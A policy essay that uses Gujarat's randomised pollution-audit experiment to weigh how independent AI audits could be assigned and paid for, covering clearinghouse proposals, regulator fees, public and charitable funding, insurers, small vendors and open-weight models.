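Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to get a pollution audit every year. Factories originally hired the auditors themselves. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. To prevent cheating, Gujarat limited each audit team to 15 factories a year, required audit firms to leave a factory after three years, and let the regulator ban auditors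 who filed false reports.

The system still worked badly. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit, well below the cost of taking all the required measurements. Some auditors had probably not taken them.

Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues tried a different system on about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked the factories at random and made four changes:

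- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

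At factories that still hired their own auditors, 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false readings by 80%, to about 6% of the total.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the factories they had been assigned to. The improvement therefore came mainly from the firms' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

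Factories also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a modest fall compared with the differences between factories. Nearly all of the fall came from reduced water pollution at the dirtiest sites. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been chance.

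The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Owners had reason to fear an accurate report only if the regulator was likely to act on it.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory, including the extra spending on pollution control, and the benefit at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four changes, but reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. They also warn that rechecking might work less well beyond two years if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

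Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the experimenters' own research centre. Factories pay a fixed price. A company can therefore pay for its own audit without choosing who does it.

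### How much of this applies to AI?

The Gujarat system would suit hiring software well because there are many vendors and the auditor's main task is a standard calculation. A city could charge each vendor a fixed fee, assign auditors at random and have someone else repeat a fifth of the calculations from the original records. If an auditor falsified ten separate results, there would be an 89% chance that at least one was rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The system would not solve New York's problem of employers declaring themselves exempt. About 30% of the factories in the Gujarat experiment submitted no audit report in a given year, and the new system didn't significantly change that.

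Assigning auditors at random is harder for frontier AI because only a few companies build the most capable models and few auditors can examine them. If three teams are qualified to assess biological risks and two have recently worked for the developer, only one independent team is left. Auditors also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for financial audits, which have the same problem.

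Rechecking would work for some parts of a frontier audit. A second team could rerun a fifth of the tests, or reread a fifth of the transcripts that an auditor had cleared. But when two experts disagree about whether a developer's safety argument is convincing, no measurement can settle the question. If auditors were paid for agreeing with the second team, they might try to guess what it would say and leave out unusual concerns, even correct ones. For judgements like this, a regulator would do better to pay auditors a flat fee and publish the disagreements.

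### A pool and a neutral assigner

The closest American proposal to the Gujarat system is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. The federation published it the day before the White House accord. Garcia and Siegel Singh object that developers either test their own systems or choose the companies that test them. They point out that car makers, toy makers and drug companies cannot simply certify their own products as safe.

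They make four recommendations:

1. Create a federal clearinghouse, the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of AI audit firms.
2. Accredit auditors through a formal process with minimum standards.
3. Provide steady funding for auditors, including new firms, from fees paid by AI companies that opt in.
4. Have the clearinghouse assign auditors to audits, so that developers cannot pick their own.

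Private firms would do the audits. Garcia and Siegel Singh explain that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral, expert oversight themselves. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to make sure agencies can still supervise private auditors.

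The proposal separates paying for an audit from choosing the auditor. Steady funding could also bring more people into a badly understaffed field, because a new firm could invest in staff without first persuading a developer to hire it.

The clearinghouse's main weakness is that its fee is optional. A developer can stay out if it expects a bad audit, or leave after getting one. If six developers paid equal fees and one left, the pool would lose a sixth of its income, so the clearinghouse might become as anxious to keep its members as an ordinary auditor is to keep a client. Congress could avoid this by making the fee compulsory for developers above a certain size, or by allowing federal agencies to buy AI only from members.

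If the government assigned auditors, an administration could send a lenient one to a company it favoured. A public lottery among all qualified auditors without conflicts of interest would make that harder, provided there were enough of them.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a pooled fund outside government. An independent manager would run it, partly because competitors that pool money could otherwise face problems under competition law. The AI Safety Fund, which supports safety research, began with such a manager, the non-profit Meridian Institute. The fund would pay only assessors with a record of finding flaws in AI systems and with strong internal security. The theft of METR's API key shows why assessors need that security. But strictly requiring experience would exclude the new firms that Garcia and Siegel Singh want to attract,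 so the fund might let newcomers start as junior partners on other teams' audits.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports a lighter model like California's, in which companies opt in and choose among competing, licensed verifiers. The companies would still be the verifiers' customers, so the public would depend on the licensing body to notice when a verifier became too lenient.

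### Fees for a public agency

A fee can instead pay for public inspectors. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines. In recent years, the fee for an application with clinical data has been over $4 million. The company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves the drug, and it cannot take the application to a more lenient American regulator. A small company can get the fee waived on its first application.

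The fees have let the FDA hire more reviewers and finish reviews sooner. In return, the agency agrees to targets for review times, which it negotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the programme. Critics worry that the agency may start to treat companies as customers because it depends on their money and on meeting its deadlines. The danger is smaller than with a private auditor, because no single company can take its business elsewhere, but the industry as a whole still has influence.

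The European Union already charges large online platforms a supervision fee based on their number of users. Revenue would be a simpler basis for charging frontier developers. At a rate of 0.05%, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay $25 million, and one with $600 million would pay $300,000. If a $60 million bill were instead split equally among six developers, the smaller company would pay $10 million, or 1.7% of its revenue.

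The fee should not depend on how many models the agency approves or how quickly. It could also pay for work that no single audit covers, such as writing new tests and rechecking private auditors. Developers would object to funding an agency that might delay their products, but drug companies agreed to fund their regulator because slow reviews cost them more than the fees did.

### Taxpayers

Public money is most useful where officials need secret information or unusual access. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Under their proposal, private firms supervised by public bodies would do most audits of governance and security, and tests that need only ordinary access. In the industries they studied, public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were high and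 a few companies dominated the market. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for AI. Their comparison of industries describes how governments have divided the work, but doesn't measure whether those divisions worked well.

Taxpayers already fund AISI and CAISI. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology has also begun independently evaluating AI models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

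If governments paid for audits, some of the world's richest companies would get their safety checks free. A government can also cut the audit budget without announcing a change in policy. It is fairer for developers to pay a fee for routine inspection of their own products.

Taxpayers have a stronger reason to pay for things that help every auditor, such as better test methods and training. An audit firm that spends two years training a specialist may lose that person to a developer, so it has little reason to train as many as the field needs. *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of a report by the US Commerce Department's NTIA, describes a shortage of qualified experts and recommends more investment in training people for this work.

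### Charities, and METR's free credits

Charities can pay for assessments that no company or government has asked for. METR could examine three Chinese models without their developers' help because it did not need a client. Donors have also supported METR in years when no law required anyone to buy an audit.

METR refuses money from AI companies. Its first large grants came through The Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative housed at TED (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). Its later donors include foundations, the UK's AISI and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

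METR's rules on personal donations have become stricter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR would consider gifts from AI company employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding (Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*). METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, including donations they direct others to make. By contrast, The Decoder reports that AVERI's first $7.5 million included money from AI company employees, who Brundage says "know where the bodies are buried". These employees may want more scrutiny, but many also own shares that would lose value after a damaging audit.

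METR accepts free API credits, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The case for accepting them is that credits cannot pay anyone's salary, and that an assessor shouldn't have to pay the company it is examining. The European code of practice similarly expects makers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, as Kahn notes.

But a company can stop giving credits to an assessor it dislikes. Credits for general research are harder to justify than credits for the company's own assessment, because they help METR with unrelated work. METR could afford to buy some of them. The roughly $400,000 worth it used in the Hugging Face inquiry is less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026. It cannot buy access to an unreleased model, though, and that is probably a stronger reason than the credits to stay on good terms with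 developers.

METR acknowledges this sort of pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It reports that it let companies leave the exercise silently, was fairly reluctant to challenge redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Refusing payment removed one reason for leniency, but METR still needed the companies' cooperation, so a legal right of access would do more for its independence than another donation.

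The $71 million METR raised in six months is a large sum for this field, but it equals about 0.14% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. METR has not stated how many years the money covers. If spread over three years, it would provide about $24 million a year, which is enough for a strong research organisation but not for auditing every frontier developer and the thousands of products built on their models.

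Relying on a few donors has its own risks. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation. Such a donor would be hard to replace. Donors can lose interest or have strong views about which dangers matter. They are more likely to fund research on AI takeover than a yearly check of hiring software, whose harms are less dramatic.

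### Customers and insurers

Customers can create demand for audits without a new law. If a bank will only buy an AI agent that has an audit certificate, the vendor has a reason to get the certificate and can recover the cost through its price.

The most developed scheme comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Former Anthropic employees founded the company, which combines certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety and reliability. According to Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to perform its audits, more than 60 security executives, including some from America's largest companies, belong to a group that supports the standard. AIUC's joint service with the American accountants' association is still a pilot and should launch fully in early 2027.

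KPMG (2026) announced in August 2026 that one of its own AI products had received the AIUC-1 certificate after more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered many kinds of failure, including false statements and attacks that hide instructions in the text an agent reads. Even if all 900 had been separate attempts to provoke the same failure, and none had succeeded, the product could still fail that way about once in 300 attempts. Because the tests were divided among many kinds of failure, they provide less evidence about each one.

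Insurers could have a financial reason to want accurate audits. Suppose an insurer covers a hiring agent for losses of $10 million, and thinks the chance of a full claim is 2% a year without an audit and 1% with a good one. A good audit would save the insurer an average of $100,000 a year in claims. If the insurer gave an $80,000 discount to a vendor that paid $50,000 for the audit, both would gain. But the insurer would lose money if it gave the discount for a careless audit that didn't lower the risk, so it would want to keep careless auditors off its list of approved auditors.

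AIUC's mixture of roles could work in the same way, since a bad certificate may lead to a claim that AIUC has to pay. But AIUC also writes the standard and accredits the auditors, and it benefits when more companies seek certificates. Fieldguide, which sells software to audit firms, has overlapping roles too. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that the company has earned the certificate for its own AI agents and that its platform supports AIUC-1 audits. None of this shows that a certificate was undeserved, but a regulator would want someone outside the group to recheck a sample of certificates.

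Insurance works only for harms that lead to claims. A person whom a hiring agent unfairly rejects may never find out, in which case the insurer pays nothing. A catastrophe, meanwhile, could cost far more than any insurer can pay, and the policy would cap the insurer's losses. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $1 trillion one. Insurers are therefore most useful for ordinary commercial failures, which lead to claims that they can afford to pay.

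### Small firms

A fixed audit price burdens the smallest companies most. A $50,000 audit would take 10% of revenue from a vendor with $500,000 in sales, but 0.1% from one with $50 million. Desai warns that if small developers cannot afford the process, much of the market will go without it. He suggests matching the requirements to the risk.

A company's size is a poor guide to the risk its products pose, however. A company with ten employees could sell software that screens a million applicants. It would be fairer to base the extent of the audit on the harm a product could do, and the fee on what the company can pay. Larger companies or taxpayers would cover the rest of the cost. A public library of tests would also help small vendors, who would then pay to run tests but not to develop them.

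Even so, small vendors should not get a blanket exemption from audits. Some would never outgrow the size limit, and larger companies could split their products among subsidiaries to stay under it. The FDA's waiver is a better model because it removes the fee but still requires the review.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its maker may earn little or nothing from it directly, so a charge on its sales would raise almost no money. Yet such models need testing before release at least as much as others do.

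Some open-weight models come from very large companies that make their money from other businesses. A charge on the whole company's revenue would apply to them. A charge based on the computing used in training would also apply to a well-funded laboratory with no sales. At an assumed rate of 0.5%, the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train would pay $500,000 before release. Universities and small non-profits could pay a lower rate, with public money making up the rest.

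Foreign developers may refuse to pay for audits. If they make their models' weights public, taxpayers and charities can fund outside auditors, who need no permission to test the models but can start only after release. The auditors would need to rent computers, but they could inspect a model's internal activity, which makes some parts of the audit easier than on a closed model. They would still not have access to the developer's training records or safety decisions.

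People also modify these models, sometimes to remove safeguards. Whoever sells or deploys an altered version should pay to have the changes checked. The original maker should not have to pay for an audit of every altered version. When someone publishes one anonymously, there is no obvious person to charge.

### Products built on another company's model

A company that builds hiring software on a frontier model can test its own product, but it cannot inspect how the developer trained the model. If 1,000 such companies each had to commission an audit of the same model, they would pay for nearly the same work 1,000 times, and the developer would probably refuse most of them access.

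The developer should pay for auditing the model and give its customers a usable summary of the results. Vendors would pay to audit what they add, such as instructions, tools and scoring rules. An employer that substantially changes the settings would pay to check those changes. If the model audit cost $2 million and the developer recovered that amount equally from 1,000 vendors, each would pay $2,000.

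This works only if the summary answers the vendors' questions. Even then, each vendor would have to test how its own product ranks CVs, and the developer's certificate should not protect the vendor from blame if that product is biased.

### Who pays in the end

Developers would pass some of the cost on to customers. A levy of 0.05% of revenue comes to one cent on a $20 monthly subscription. A small vendor that has to pay $50,000 and competes with much larger companies would find it harder to pass on the cost, because its rivals can spread the same bill over far more sales. Its owners would then bear more of the cost, or the vendor might leave the market.

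It is reasonable to pass some of the cost of audits on to people who use AI, since they benefit from it and can choose to pay for safer products. People who never chose to use the system, such as job applicants, have the strongest claim not to pay. An employer might charge people to apply to cover the cost of its audits, and a law that requires audits of hiring tools should forbid that.
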